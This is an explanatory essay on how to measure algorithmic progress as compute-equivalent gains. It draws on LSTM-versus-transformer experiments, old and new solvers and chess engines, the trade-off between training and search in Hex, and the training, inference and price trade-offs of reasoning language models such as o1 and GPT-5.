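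Small errors in the fitted exponent become large errors over several orders of magnitude of compute. Over five orders of magnitude, a gain that grows as C^0.34 rises about 50-fold, while one that grows as C^0.24 rises 16-fold and one that grows as C^0.44 rises 160-fold. When Gundlach and colleagues tested how sensitive their result was to the fitted exponents, they got figures from 485 to 35,860. That range includes the earlier estimate of 22,000, but also values low enough to leave most of that estimate unexplained. The experiment is good evidence that the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with scale, but much weaker evidence for the size of the advantage at 10^22 FLOP.

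The team could check the transformer's slope, an exponent of 0.094, against other groups' results. Another group that used the same tokenization found 0.092 to 0.106. The Chinchilla researchers found 0.154 with different text and tokenization, so the exponent also depends on the data. There was very little to check the LSTM's slope against, and researchers have had less reason to measure it since.

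Studies that use records of published models have not yet been able to settle the question either. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) notes that efficiency might improve faster at 10^25 FLOP than at 10^21, but there was too little data to test this, so its estimates assume that the rate of improvement doesn't depend on scale.

Training larger LSTMs would be a better test, and it seems affordable. Karpathy's $73 rebuild of GPT-2 took three hours on eight H100 chips, which provide on the order of 10^19 FLOP in that time, at least a hundred times more than the largest LSTM run in the paper. An LSTM reads text one piece at a time, so it is harder to spread over many chips and would take longer to train, which is a real disadvantage that counting operations doesn't capture. Erdil and Besiroglu note more generally that part of a new design's advantage can be how well it runs in parallel.

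#### Was the LSTM tuned well enough?

In 2017, Gábor Melis, Chris Dyer and Phil Blunsom retuned several language model designs with the same automated search and found that well-tuned ordinary LSTMs beat newer designs that had supposedly overtaken them. A network's score depends on its hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate, and researchers usually put more effort into tuning the method they propose than the one they compare it with. If the old method has worse settings, it appears to need more compute than it does, and the new method's gain looks too large.

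Gundlach and colleagues started from Melis's settings, searched for the best learning rates with equal effort for every design, and checked that a one-layer LSTM did better than a two-layer one at their smallest and largest sizes. Melis and his colleagues had used dropout because they worked with much smaller collections of text, where the main danger is that a network memorises its examples. When Gundlach and colleagues turned dropout off, the loss of an LSTM with 3.3 million weights fell from 6.5 to 5.9.

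That is a large effect for one setting. Going from 4.6 above the floor to 4.0 would take more than four times as much compute with the transformer's exponent of 0.094, and even more with the LSTM's smaller exponent. The transformer's advantage at small scale is only a factor of 7.9. If the team missed another setting with a similar effect, the true advantage could be a lot lower.

It is harder to guess whether it would also change the slope. Gundlach and colleagues say that "golden" hyperparameters could shrink the gaps they measured or even change the scaling relationship. Their example is SGD, which researchers long considered much worse than newer procedures for training transformers, until a 2025 study found only a small difference with the right settings. The field also took years to learn how to scale transformers well, as they note, and nobody has made a similar effort with LSTMs.

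There is also a bias in the other direction. The LSTM in these experiments has a 2012 design, but Gundlach and colleagues trained it with AdamW, a modern learning-rate schedule and GPT-2's way of dividing up text, none of which were available in 2012. The comparison therefore isolates the change of network design, and an LSTM trained entirely with 2012 methods would presumably have done worse. Giving the LSTM every modern advantage it can use is right for finding out whether the transformer mattered, but not for finding out how much further 2012 methods could have gone with more compute.

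Gundlach and colleagues did not test improvements in training data, for which they relied on other people's estimates, or in what developers do to a model after its main training. Epoch AI would like to see the experiment repeated at larger scale with both included. It also reports, after speaking with Gundlach, that the team used small models because it was short of compute.

### Old solvers on new machines

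Researchers in other parts of computing have run cleaner versions of this experiment, because old programs often still work. A solver, for example, is a program that searches for an answer to a precisely stated problem. Researchers can run an old and a new solver on both an old and a new computer. Comparing the old solver's performance on the two computers gives the improvement from hardware, and comparing the two solvers on the same computer gives the improvement from algorithms. People have done this with chess programs too.

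Erdil and Besiroglu summarise two such studies. Thorsten Koch and colleagues (2022) looked at solvers for linear programs, which find the best plan subject to a set of simple constraints, such as the cheapest way to ship goods from several warehouses. They also looked at mixed-integer programs, which are much harder because some of the quantities have to be whole numbers. Between 2001 and 2020, they found that:

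| | Hardware | Algorithms | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear programs | about 20 times | about 9 times | about 180 times |
| Mixed-integer programs | about 20 times | about 50 times | about 1,000 times |

Johannes Fichte, Markus Hecher and Stefan Szeider (2020) compared solvers for SAT, the problem of deciding whether any combination of true and false values makes a logical formula true. They found that over 20 years, better algorithms helped at least as much as better hardware.

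These studies avoid most of the problems with the LSTM experiment. A solver's answer is right or wrong, so there is no threshold to choose. The researchers ran both programs on real problems, so they didn't need to extend a fitted line. A solver also has no training run, so the only thing to count is the time it takes to find an answer. Old solvers may still run with poor settings, but this is probably a smaller problem than for a neural network retrained from scratch.

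The gap between two solvers can depend on the size of the problem, just as the gap between an LSTM and a transformer depends on the size of the training run. The factors of 9 and 50 therefore may not be typical of algorithms, and they don't rule out a figure in the thousands for language models. Erdil and Besiroglu's comparison with an algorithm that has a large fixed overhead applies here too. They also cite Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, who in 2021 distinguished improvements that help at every scale from improvements that adapt a method to bigger computers.

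An average over a set of test problems depends on which problems are in the set. A 2021 survey by Yash Sherry and Neil Thompson, covering 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers, found that around half of algorithm families had improved little or not at all. For problems of moderate size, the others had typically improved at least as fast as Moore's law. The LSTM result looks a lot like the pattern in that survey, with most of the progress coming from a few inventions and the benefit growing with size. Thompson is also one of Gundlach's co-authors.

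### When no amount of compute would be enough

Both kinds of experiment run into trouble when the old method never reaches the target performance. An old solver may still be running when the researchers stop it, and an LSTM may level off at a loss that a transformer easily gets below.

Gundlach and colleagues do not find a ceiling like this for the LSTM, but their method would have trouble finding one. They let the loss floor vary when fitting each design, got a value close to 1.9 for all of them, and then used 1.9 throughout. With a shared floor, the formula guarantees that an LSTM with enough compute can match any transformer. The models they trained had losses of more than twice the floor, so the data give little evidence of where either curve would end. If the LSTM's loss levels off at 2.5, say, then no amount of compute would let it match a transformer with a loss below 2.5, and the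 transformer's advantage could not be expressed as 3,360 or any other number.

The question of whether to call such an advantage infinite came up in a discussion of *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, a post from the research organisation Forethought about what would happen if AI systems took over AI research and improved their own software very quickly. Tom Davidson, who wrote the post with a colleague, also led the 2023 paper that introduced the compute-equivalent gain. The post uses a related measure, effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain from better software. According to the post, effective compute has recently risen about 10-fold a year, and each further 10-fold increase is equivalent to a year of AI progress.

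On this scale, 30 years of progress would need software to become 10^30 times more efficient, which is hard to believe. Forethought considered it more likely that such progress would come from a major paradigm change, without much increase in effective compute.

One reader found this confusing because, if effective compute means the amount of compute the old paradigm would need to match the new performance, any large improvement is by definition a large increase in effective compute. The reader wondered whether Davidson meant that this amount was infinite, because the old paradigm would never reach that performance.

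Davidson replied that the size of the increase depends on which paradigm is used to measure it. He imagined a new paradigm in which doubling compute helps as much as multiplying it by 1,000 does today. Suppose algorithms within that paradigm then became 100 times more efficient. A factor of 100 is about 6.6 doublings, each worth a factor of 1,000 in the old paradigm, so the same improvement equals a factor of about 10^20 in old-paradigm compute. This is the reference dependence Gundlach described, with much bigger numbers.

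I think that reply answers the first half of the question better than the second.

The post assumes that the old paradigm would reach the new performance given 10^20 times more compute. Nobody will ever have that much, so the difference between 10^20 and infinity hardly matters in practice, but it does matter when averaging gains. A single infinite gain makes the average infinite, and replacing it with an arbitrary large number makes the average depend on the number chosen. The post also warns that its forecast would be too cautious if researchers found designs that scale better than past ones, which is when units based on the old method are least useful.

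When the old method never reaches the new method's error, a researcher can still report a lower bound on the compute gain. Karpathy's modern digit reader reached 1.59% error with about 3.5 times the 1989 training compute, while the 1989 recipe had a higher error even with more images and about 30 times the compute. If more compute never makes the old recipe worse, the gain at that error is at least 30/3.5, or about 8.6. The gain could be 10 or a million, and the experiment can't distinguish between them.

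With many test problems, it is better to treat the failures as censored values, which are measurements known only to be above some limit. An example is the survival time of a patient who is still alive when a study ends. If an old solver hasn't finished after a day, its time is "more than a day". Dropping that problem from the average would remove a case where the new solver helped most, and recording the time as exactly one day would also understate the new solver's advantage. Methods for survival data can use the limit as a lower bound. They still need an assumption about how long the unfinished runs would have taken, and if many runs are unfinished, the result depends mostly on that assumption.

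If there is good evidence that the old method has levelled off, it is better to give no ratio. A few well-tuned large runs that barely improve on smaller ones would be fairly good evidence. The researcher can then report the old method's best score, the compute at which it stopped improving, and the compute the new method needs to pass that score. A forecaster would learn more from these three numbers than from an infinite gain.

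## Training compute and search compute in game-playing programs

Chess programs have played the same game for decades, and an engine from the 1990s can still play one from this year, so researchers already have a benchmark that old and new systems share. They still have to choose whether to count the compute used for training, the compute the program uses on each move, or both.

The usual measure of playing strength is the Elo rating, in which the difference between two players' ratings predicts their results. A player rated 100 points above an opponent should score about 64% of the points, and one rated 400 above should score about 91%. Only these differences are meaningful, so ratings from two separate lists are hard to compare.

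While playing, a chess program uses nearly all of its compute for search, which means trying out moves and replies and evaluating the resulting positions. The same program plays better when it searches more, so its strength depends on its compute budget.

### Adding training to play

If a program takes T operations to train and s operations per move, then over n moves it uses

T + n · s

operations in total. Suppose, with invented numbers, that program A needs no training and spends 10^12 operations on each move. Program B needs 10^21 operations of training but only 10^10 per move, and the two play equally well. They have used the same amount of compute after

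n = 10^21 / (10^12 − 10^10) ≈ 1.01 × 10^9 moves.

| Moves played | Total for A | Total for B | B divided by A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10^15 | 10^21 | 1,000,000 |
| 1 million | 10^18 | 10^21 | 1,000 |
| 1.01 billion | 10^21 | 10^21 | 1 |
| 1 trillion | 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^22 | 0.011 |

*Invented numbers, for illustration only.*

At 40 moves a game, a billion moves is about 25 million games, so program A needs less compute for a single match and program B needs less for a website that plays billions of games. Real comparisons are harder because programs are rarely equally strong and developers often don't publish operation counts.

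### What Stockfish and AlphaZero used

*Historic trends in chess AI*, by AI Impacts, dates superhuman chess programs to 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. IBM said Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, using purpose-built chips. Stockfish, a free program that volunteers develop, long used a similar design. People wrote the rules for evaluating a position, such as how much a bishop or a safe king is worth, and a fast search skipped lines of play that could not affect the choice of move.

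*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaZero, which replaced the hand-written rules with a neural network. The network learned entirely from games the program played against itself, and it steers the search toward promising moves. Silver and colleagues played AlphaZero against Stockfish 8 with one minute per move.

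| | Stockfish 8 | AlphaZero (chess) |
|---|---|---|
| Positions searched per second | 70 million | 80,000 |
| Positions searched per move | 4.2 billion | 4.8 million |
| Hardware in play | 64 processor threads | 4 TPUs (Google's AI chips) |
| Self-play games | none | 44 million, in 9 hours on 5,000 TPUs |
| Training of the network | none | 64 newer TPUs over the same 9 hours |

AlphaZero won 28 of the 100 games and drew the rest, which corresponds to a lead of about 100 Elo.

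During self-play, AlphaZero searched 800 positions per move in 40 milliseconds, or 20,000 a second. That is exactly a quarter of its match speed on four TPUs, so each self-play game probably had one TPU of the same kind. If so, 5,000 TPUs searched about 3.2 trillion positions in nine hours of training, as many as AlphaZero would search in 675,000 match moves. A 100-game match takes roughly 8,000 moves, about 1% of that number.

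Positions are a poor unit for comparing AlphaZero with Stockfish because Stockfish could search 3.2 trillion of them in about 13 hours on its 64 threads, which would make AlphaZero's training look trivial.

Silver and colleagues don't give operation counts for AlphaZero, but a similar program allows a rough estimate. Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, describes an AlphaZero-type program whose network has 6.32 million weights. Most of these belong to filters that the network applies at each of the board's 64 squares, so evaluating one position takes roughly 800 million operations. Stockfish 8 searched about 1.1 million positions a second on each thread, which leaves a few thousand processor cycles per position. AlphaZero searched almost 900 times fewer positions, so it would have used less compute in play than Stockfish only if its network needed no more than a few million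 operations per position, and it almost certainly needed far more.

Stockfish 8 searched nearly 900 times as many positions as AlphaZero, but AlphaZero very probably used more operations in both training and play. If so, Stockfish 8 used less total compute, however many moves the two programs played.

That comparison holds thinking time fixed, not strength. AlphaZero could have matched Stockfish's strength with less than a minute per move. In Braun's program, when the amount of search is already large, gaining 100 Elo takes about three to five times as much search. Reducing AlphaZero's search by that factor would probably not make up for the difference in operations per position.

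DeepMind's Go programs came to use less compute during play. DeepMind reported that the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol in 2016 ran on 48 TPUs, while its successor AlphaGo Zero ran on four. AlphaZero passed the 2016 version after eight hours of training, and Silver and colleagues note that DeepMind eventually trained AlphaGo Zero for 100 times that long. They played AlphaZero against a version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days. Both had four TPUs and a minute per move, and AlphaZero won 60 games to 40. Because the two programs had the same hardware and time during play, the eightfold reduction in compute that Hernandez and Brown found between them is a reduction in training compute.

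### Does Stockfish's testing count as training?

The table lists Stockfish 8 as using no training compute, which is true only if training compute means the compute used in the final training run. Since 2013 its developers have tested changes on Fishtest, a network of computers lent by volunteers. Each proposed version plays up to tens of thousands of games against a reference version, and the developers keep the change only if the results are good enough. Fishtest has used more than 20,900 years of processor time and played over 10.3 billion games.

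Fishtest has used far more compute than Stockfish uses in play. A one-minute move on 64 threads takes a little over an hour of processor time, so Fishtest's total equals about 170 million such moves, if a processor-year means one thread running for a year. AlphaZero's self-play used as much compute as 675,000 of its own moves. The Fishtest total includes about ten years of testing after Stockfish 8 came out, so only part of it belongs to the program that AlphaZero beat, but even 1% of it would equal 1.7 million moves, which is more than the AlphaZero figure.

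Fishtest serves some of the same purpose as training, because the results of many games determine how the program changes. The Stockfish project calls the reliable availability of testing resources "key for the progress of the engine". The testing seems to have worked. When the project released version 11, which still evaluated positions without a neural network, it estimated that the program was 150 Elo stronger than the version that lost to AlphaZero. That gain is larger than the margin of the loss, but ratings from a program's games against its own earlier versions tend to be too high.

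The argument against counting Fishtest is that it resembles the experiments developers run before a final training run, and the usual figures for AlphaZero leave out such experiments. For example, AlphaGo Zero's developers used an automated search to tune the settings of its game search, and AlphaZero reused those settings. AlphaZero's reported 5,000 TPUs for nine hours do not include that tuning or any of DeepMind's failed attempts.

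A comparison can reasonably include or leave out the compute used for testing and experiments, as long as it treats both programs the same way. Someone who wants to rebuild a known program can leave it out, which makes Stockfish 8's training compute zero. Someone who wants to know how much compute it takes to develop a program of that strength should include it, but then the comparison can't be finished, because DeepMind did not publish its total. Counting Fishtest for Stockfish but only the final training run for AlphaZero would make the older method seem to need much more compute than it did.

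In 2020, Stockfish 12 added a small neural network trained on millions of positions. Since then, Stockfish has also used training compute in the ordinary sense. Its developers removed the hand-written evaluation in 2023.

### How much search can training replace?

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) directly measured how much search compute can substitute for training compute. Jones chose Hex, a game in which two players try to connect opposite sides of a board, because he could make it harder by enlarging the board. He trained about 200 networks with AlphaZero's method on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, varying the networks' depth and width and the length of training. He saved 2,800 snapshots during training and rated them by playing them against each other. MoHex, which plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9, set the top of the rating scale.

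Ten times more training compute added about 500 Elo between random and perfect play. A program with twice its opponent's compute won about two thirds of the games. Each step up in board size multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by seven, so going from 3×3 to 9×9 multiplied it by more than 100,000. Changing the task can therefore affect the compute needed far more than improving the method. In image recognition, Hernandez and Brown found a 44-fold gain in compute efficiency over seven years.

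To measure how training compute trades off against search compute, Jones took programs trained with a search of 64 positions per move on the 9×9 board and varied their search in play from 1 to 512 positions. For the same playing strength, each tenfold increase in training compute reduced the compute needed in play by a factor of about 15, down to a minimum search of one position.

Since log10(15) is about 1.18, Jones's result means that at a fixed strength

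s = K · T^(−1.18),

where K is a constant. Putting this into T + n·s and finding the lowest total gives

T = 1.18 · n · s.

Total compute for a given strength is then lowest when about 54% goes to training and 46% to play, whatever the number of moves. If a developer expects 100 times more moves, total compute is lowest with about 8 times as much training compute and about one-twelfth as much search compute per move. A developer who wants to minimize only training compute would instead train less and rely on very deep search.

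Jones expected compute in play to be worth much less than compute in training, and was surprised that one could replace the other so easily. He attributes this to search having to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve play across all the positions that might come up.

Jones's exchange rate comes from one method on one small board, and results for training compute alone differ in other games. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, trained AlphaZero-type programs on Connect Four and Pentago, a five-in-a-row game on a board with rotating quarters. Playing strength grew as training compute to the power 0.55, or about 220 Elo for a tenfold increase, less than half of what Jones found in Hex. They don't know why, but they suggest the choice of games or network designs as possible reasons. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling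 and Zipf's Law*, a 2024 follow-up on four board games, kept the search at 300 steps per move in both training and play, so its results don't show whether Jones's exchange rate holds in those games.

Most of the compute used to train an AlphaZero-type program goes to search during self-play. Neumann and Gros count only self-play as training compute, because their networks evaluated about 2,000 positions there for every example they trained on.

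If Neumann and Gros's results carried over to chess and Go, AlphaZero's developers could have used networks up to 100 times larger and got a stronger program from the same training compute. But a larger network takes longer to evaluate each position, so the program searches fewer positions in a given time. When Neumann and Gros gave fully trained Connect Four programs the same compute per move, larger networks did better up to a certain size, and then the trend broke down. With more compute per move, it broke down at a larger size. The best network size to train therefore depends on how much compute the program will have for each move.

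#### A small chess program in 2026

Braun trained his chess program for two and a half days on eight GPUs. He then tested the same network at five search budgets against Stockfish 13, limiting how many positions Stockfish could search. At each budget he played two 100-game matches and took the rating from the more even one.

| Positions searched per move | Elo | Gain over row above | Stockfish 13's positions per move | Program's score |
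|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (network only) | 1,658 | | 1,000 | 44% |
| 100 | 2,456 | 798 | 10,000 | 48% |
| 1,000 | 2,925 | 469 | 50,000 | 45% |
| 10,000 | 3,114 | 189 | 100,000 | 52% |
| 100,000 | 3,251 | 137 | 200,000 | 53% |

Every row has the same training compute, about 100 billion search steps. Play uses as much compute as training after about a billion moves at 100 positions per move, or about a million moves at 100,000 positions per move. These figures are rough, partly because Braun started training with a smaller network, so the early steps used less compute.

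A report of this program's training compute and its rating of 3,251 should also include the 100,000 positions it searches per move, because the same network is almost 1,600 points weaker without search. The same problem comes up with language models that reason at length before they answer.

The fourth column shows that the network's advantage shrinks as both programs search more. With 100 positions, it roughly matches Stockfish with 100 times as many, but with 100,000 it matches Stockfish with only twice as many. Silver and colleagues found the opposite in 2017, when AlphaZero gained more from extra thinking time than Stockfish did. Both results may be right, because Stockfish 13 has its own trained network, and Braun's program ran 16 searches in parallel at its largest budget, which makes each search less well informed.

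### Old engines on new computers

Christiano (2021), in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, proposed a chess version of the solver experiments that would also measure adaptation to bigger computers. He suggested two matches:

1. Run the old engine on its original hardware and find how little compute the new engine needs to beat it.
2. Run the new engine on its own hardware and find how much compute the old engine needs to beat it.

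Suppose the new engine needs 1% of the old engine's compute in the first match, and the old engine needs 10,000 times the new engine's compute in the second. Software has then become 100 times more efficient at the old level of play and 10,000 times more efficient at the new one. The extra factor of 100 at the new level is adaptation, which would not have helped anyone with an old computer.

An amateur experimenter known as Hippke slowed down Stockfish 8, which has no neural network, to estimate how well it would play on older hardware. From his results, Christiano estimated that modern algorithms would have won the 1995 computer chess championship with about 50 times less compute than the winner, Fritz. Hardware improved by far more than 1,000-fold over the period. The difference in compute is larger for Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov. Hippke estimated that Stockfish 8 would play at Kasparov's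 level on a 100 MHz home computer from 1994, which could search only a few thousand positions a second.

Hippke (2021), in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, first tried Rebel 6, one of the strongest engines of the 1990s, against a modern version of Stockfish. Rebel 6 lost all 1,000 games, which shows that it was much weaker but not by how much. Hippke then compared two versions of Stockfish and found that version 3, from 2013, needed about 32 times as much compute as version 13, from 2021, to play equally well.

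Good home computers ran Stockfish about eight times faster in 2021 than in 2013. Hippke found that this speedup alone added 189 Elo to the old version. An independent rating list puts the old and new versions 379 Elo apart, so hardware would account for about half of the gap. Stockfish's own tests put the gap at 631 Elo, of which hardware would account for only 30%. Hippke tested only games of 30 seconds or less.

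Tom Adamczewski concluded instead from chess ratings that hardware had been about twice as important as software. This split depends on how much compute the engines already use. Hippke says that a doubling of compute adds about 300 Elo when an engine has very little, but only about 30 after ten more doublings. Faster computers therefore helped most when computers were slow, so a study of earlier decades could reasonably credit hardware with more of the progress than a study of 2013 to 2021 does.

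Hippke's 32-fold figure also omits training compute. He used default settings, under which Stockfish 13 evaluates positions with a neural network, so some of the saving in play came from extra compute used in training. Christiano had asked experimenters to exclude knowledge that engines got from computers too large for the old developers to afford, because he wanted to know what human research had achieved, and the network would inflate that estimate. Leaving the network out answers his question better, but it removes the method that replaced hand-written evaluation.

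The replies to Christiano's post suggest that which method needs less compute depends on the compute budget. Hippke reports that Leela, a neural-network chess engine, gains slightly more than traditional engines from extra compute but does worse than they do with little compute. In Go, the older programs seem to have no such advantage at low compute. Another reader pointed out that the neural-network program KataGo plays at a strong amateur level on a single processor core while considering one line of play per move, and that the older Go programs can't reach that level even on large computing clusters.

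## Training compute, thinking time and price in language models

In late 2024, language models began trading off training against search, as game programs had long done. OpenAI's o1, the first "reasoning model", writes out many steps of working before it answers, and each step adds to the compute used.

Developers train language models in stages. In pre-training, a network learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large collection of text. All later training is called post-training. To make a reasoning model, developers train the pre-trained network on worked examples of reasoning and then use reinforcement learning (RL). In RL, the model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training makes it more likely to repeat whatever led to correct answers.

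Toby Ord points out in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025) that the RL stage initially used so little compute that developers could multiply it by 10 or 100 before doubling total training compute. Inference compute grew much more, because the network runs again for every token it writes. An answer thirty times as long takes roughly thirty times the compute.

### What reasoning is worth in pre-training compute

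In August 2025 Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI estimated the compute-equivalent gain from reasoning. They fitted an S-shaped curve of benchmark score against pre-training compute for one family of models, such as OpenAI's GPT series. They then paired a reasoning model with the ordinary model it probably came from, and used the curve to estimate how much pre-training compute the ordinary model would have needed to match its score.

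Ho and Berg's main example compares o1 with GPT-4o. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level multiple-choice science questions, GPT-4o would have needed about nine times its pre-training compute to match o1. They also compared the models on MATH level 5 (competition problems for high-school students) and OTIS Mock AIME (practice papers for a harder maths contest). They then tried a second pair of models, assuming that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet is Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training added. Their central estimate is a gain equivalent to about 10 times the pre-training compute, with individual estimates ranging from 1 to 100 times.

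One estimate is that the reasoning models probably took less than 20% more training compute than their ordinary counterparts. If the gain of 10 is right, meaning that reasoning improves performance as much as 10 times the training compute would, the matched-performance ratio for training is about 0.1, or 0.12 at most.

Ho and Berg call their own estimates highly uncertain. They had few models to fit a curve to, and the Claude pairing is a guess. The ordinary models on the curve improved through better algorithms as well as more compute. This makes compute look more effective than it was, so the gain from reasoning probably comes out too low. The estimates are also less reliable near the top of an S-shaped curve, where a point or two of score corresponds to a big change in compute.

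The gain also varies with the benchmark. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet's largest thinking budget, the gain was four times higher on Mock AIME than on GPQA Diamond. Reasoning made essentially no difference on about 10% of the benchmarks for which Epoch AI had suitable pairs. It seems to help little with creative writing or with guessing where someone took a photograph. Ho and Berg suspect that it helps most on tasks whose answers are easy to check, which benchmarks tend to use.

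In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes lists reasoning training among changes that are "not really quantifiable" as efficiency. That seems too strong for tasks that models can do with or without it, since a smaller model with reasoning training can match a larger one without it. It is fair for the hardest problems, which a model without reasoning training might not solve at any size. Ho and Berg acknowledge a similar limit when the gain is very large, because the equivalent pre-training run may be impossible for lack of text.

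### GPT-5 against GPT-4.5

OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, is the nearest thing to a real-world test of that estimate. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that GPT-5's final training run very likely used less compute than that of GPT-4.5, its immediate predecessor. That had never happened in the GPT series, where each earlier generation used about 100 times more compute than the last. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* estimates that GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP of pre-training compute to stay on trend.

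Epoch AI uses round numbers to illustrate how reasoning techniques can reduce the pre-training needed for a given performance. Until recently, most developers spent about 100 times more compute on pre-training than on post-training, so GPT-4.5 might have used $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training. With reasoning techniques, the same $2 million of post-training could give the same overall performance with only $20 million of pre-training. The dollar figures are illustrative and don't come from OpenAI's accounts. The tenfold saving in pre-training is a rough estimate from limited data, and it depends on the benchmark.

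GPT-5 did better than GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks, including coding and search. If Epoch AI is right that GPT-5 also used less training compute, then the training compute needed to reach GPT-4.5's scores on those tasks fell, since GPT-5 could presumably have matched them with no more than it used. Finding the direction of the change doesn't require choosing a threshold, but its size is unknown because OpenAI has not published either model's training compute.

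GPT-5 may still have taken more compute to develop. OpenAI's projected spending on research compute, which covers experiments as well as final runs, rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. Epoch AI also says a larger model may have written some of the training data, which would add to the compute used in development.

A smaller GPT-5 also does not mean that bigger pre-training runs had stopped working. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* checks this with eight Llama 3 models, ranging from 1 billion to 405 billion weights, that Meta released within eight months of each other in 2024. Algorithms had little time to improve between releases, so the differences in score come mostly from compute. GPT-4.5, which used about ten times GPT-4's pre-training compute, did at least as well as the Llama trend predicted.

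Epoch AI's explanation is that OpenAI was short of time. RL on a model the size of GPT-4.5 would have needed more experiments and more specially made training data than OpenAI had time for, and its competitors were doing better at coding. RL compute was growing fast, by one estimate tenfold every four months, and would soon be a large part of the total. Epoch AI therefore expected GPT-6 to take more training compute than GPT-4.5. In that case, developers would use the saving to build a better model, and the frontier-compute ratio would go back above 1.

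### Paying for it with every answer

None of these training figures includes the compute used to generate longer answers. In Epoch AI's tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet even with extended thinking turned off. Turning extended thinking on multiplied the token count by a further 10 to 20.

A rough calculation shows when this outweighs the saving in training. A model with ten times the training compute is a bigger network, so each token takes more compute. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) cites a rule of thumb that compute per token grows with the square root of training compute, so each token would take about 3.2 times as much. Let C be the training compute of an ordinary model and s its compute per answer. Two routes then lead to about the same score.

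| Route to the same score | Training compute | Compute per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Bigger ordinary model | 10 C | 3.2 s |
| Reasoning model writing 30 times as many tokens | 1.01 C | 30 s |

*Rough figures, which combine estimates from different models.*

The two totals for training and use, calculated as for the chess programs, are equal once the reasoning model has used about ten times its training compute on answers. Ord says that major AI companies were already starting to use more compute to serve customers than to train models. If a company's short answers already take as much compute as training did, and all of them become long, the reasoning route uses more than twice as much in total. But many questions don't need a long answer, and the reasoning model can give a short one.

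#### How much comes from length

Ho and Berg attributed roughly half of the gain to reasoning training and half to the extra thinking when the model is used. Ord thinks this overstates the effect of training, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes longer answers even with its thinking turned off, and some of the gain they attribute to training comes from those longer answers.

Ord used the same data to separate what RL adds at a fixed answer length from what longer answers add. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of tokens it writes, and Ord extended this line back to the length of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers. The gap between the line and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's actual score at that length is the gain from RL, and the rise along the line is the gain from longer answers.

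| Benchmark | Points from RL at the old length | Points from longer answers | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

A straight line can't continue all the way to 0% or 100%. Ord says an S-shaped curve would probably fit Mock AIME better, but that the gain from RL stays much smaller whichever curve he uses. He tested only one pair of models from one company. He notes that if Claude 3.7 Sonnet had other improvements over its supposed base, the part due to RL would be even smaller.

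A bigger problem is that the split between RL and answer length depends on which is added first. Ord credits RL with what it adds to short answers and gives length the rest. But RL is what taught the model to make good use of a long chain of thought, as he says himself. If an ordinary model gains little from writing thirty times as much, lengthening its answers before adding RL would credit nearly all the gain to RL. Ord's figures are better read as showing that most of the gain is unavailable to someone who won't pay for long answers. On MATH level 5, the gain would have been 6 points instead of 34 without the longer answers.

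#### How far RL can go

In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Ord then examines what happens as developers use more RL. He uses two charts from OpenAI's announcement of o1, which show scores on AIME, the maths contest that Mock AIME imitates. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axes, but each seems to cover a 100-fold range. Over that range, more compute at use raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while more RL compute raised it from about 33% to 66%. The score rose about half as fast with RL compute, so going from 20% to 80% would take about 10,000 times more of it. A later chart for o3, o1's successor, is consistent with this, showing a rise from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold range.

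By this rule, ten times more RL gives about the same benefit as making answers three times as long. While RL was a tiny part of training, this added little to the total compute. If o1's total training compute was 1.01 times its pre-training compute and o3's was 1.1 times, OpenAI got this benefit with about 9% more training compute. In July 2025, a chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4 had used about as much compute for RL as for pre-training. From there, another tenfold increase in RL multiplies total training compute by 5.5, and later tenfold increases multiply it by nearly ten.

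Ord estimates that matching the jump between two GPT generations would take about a million times more RL compute. His estimate assumes that a 1,000-fold increase in inference compute can replace a 100-fold increase in pre-training, a figure he takes from Jones's Hex experiments and from Epoch AI. Jones's own exchange rate, a factor of 15 in inference compute for each tenfold increase in training, gives only about 225, which lowers the RL requirement to about 50,000 times. Neither increase is feasible once RL takes half of the training budget, but the difference shows how uncertain the estimate is.

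The rule also describes the methods of 2024 and 2025, and better methods can move the whole curve. Epoch AI reports that in April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to solve about 27% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems. In December, GPT-5.2 at a low effort setting needed about 5 million to solve the same share. The extra compute needed to run a model may therefore be large when a capability first appears, then shrink fairly quickly.

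### From compute to price

In the FrontierMath example the number of tokens fell about 8.6-fold, but the cost fell only about 3-fold, because GPT-5.2's tokens were more expensive. Developers of commercial models rarely publish operation counts, so researchers often use prices instead. An answer's price is roughly

tokens × FLOP per token × cost per FLOP × markup.

Only the first two factors measure compute. Cost per FLOP depends on the price of the chips and how heavily they are used, and the markup depends on competition.

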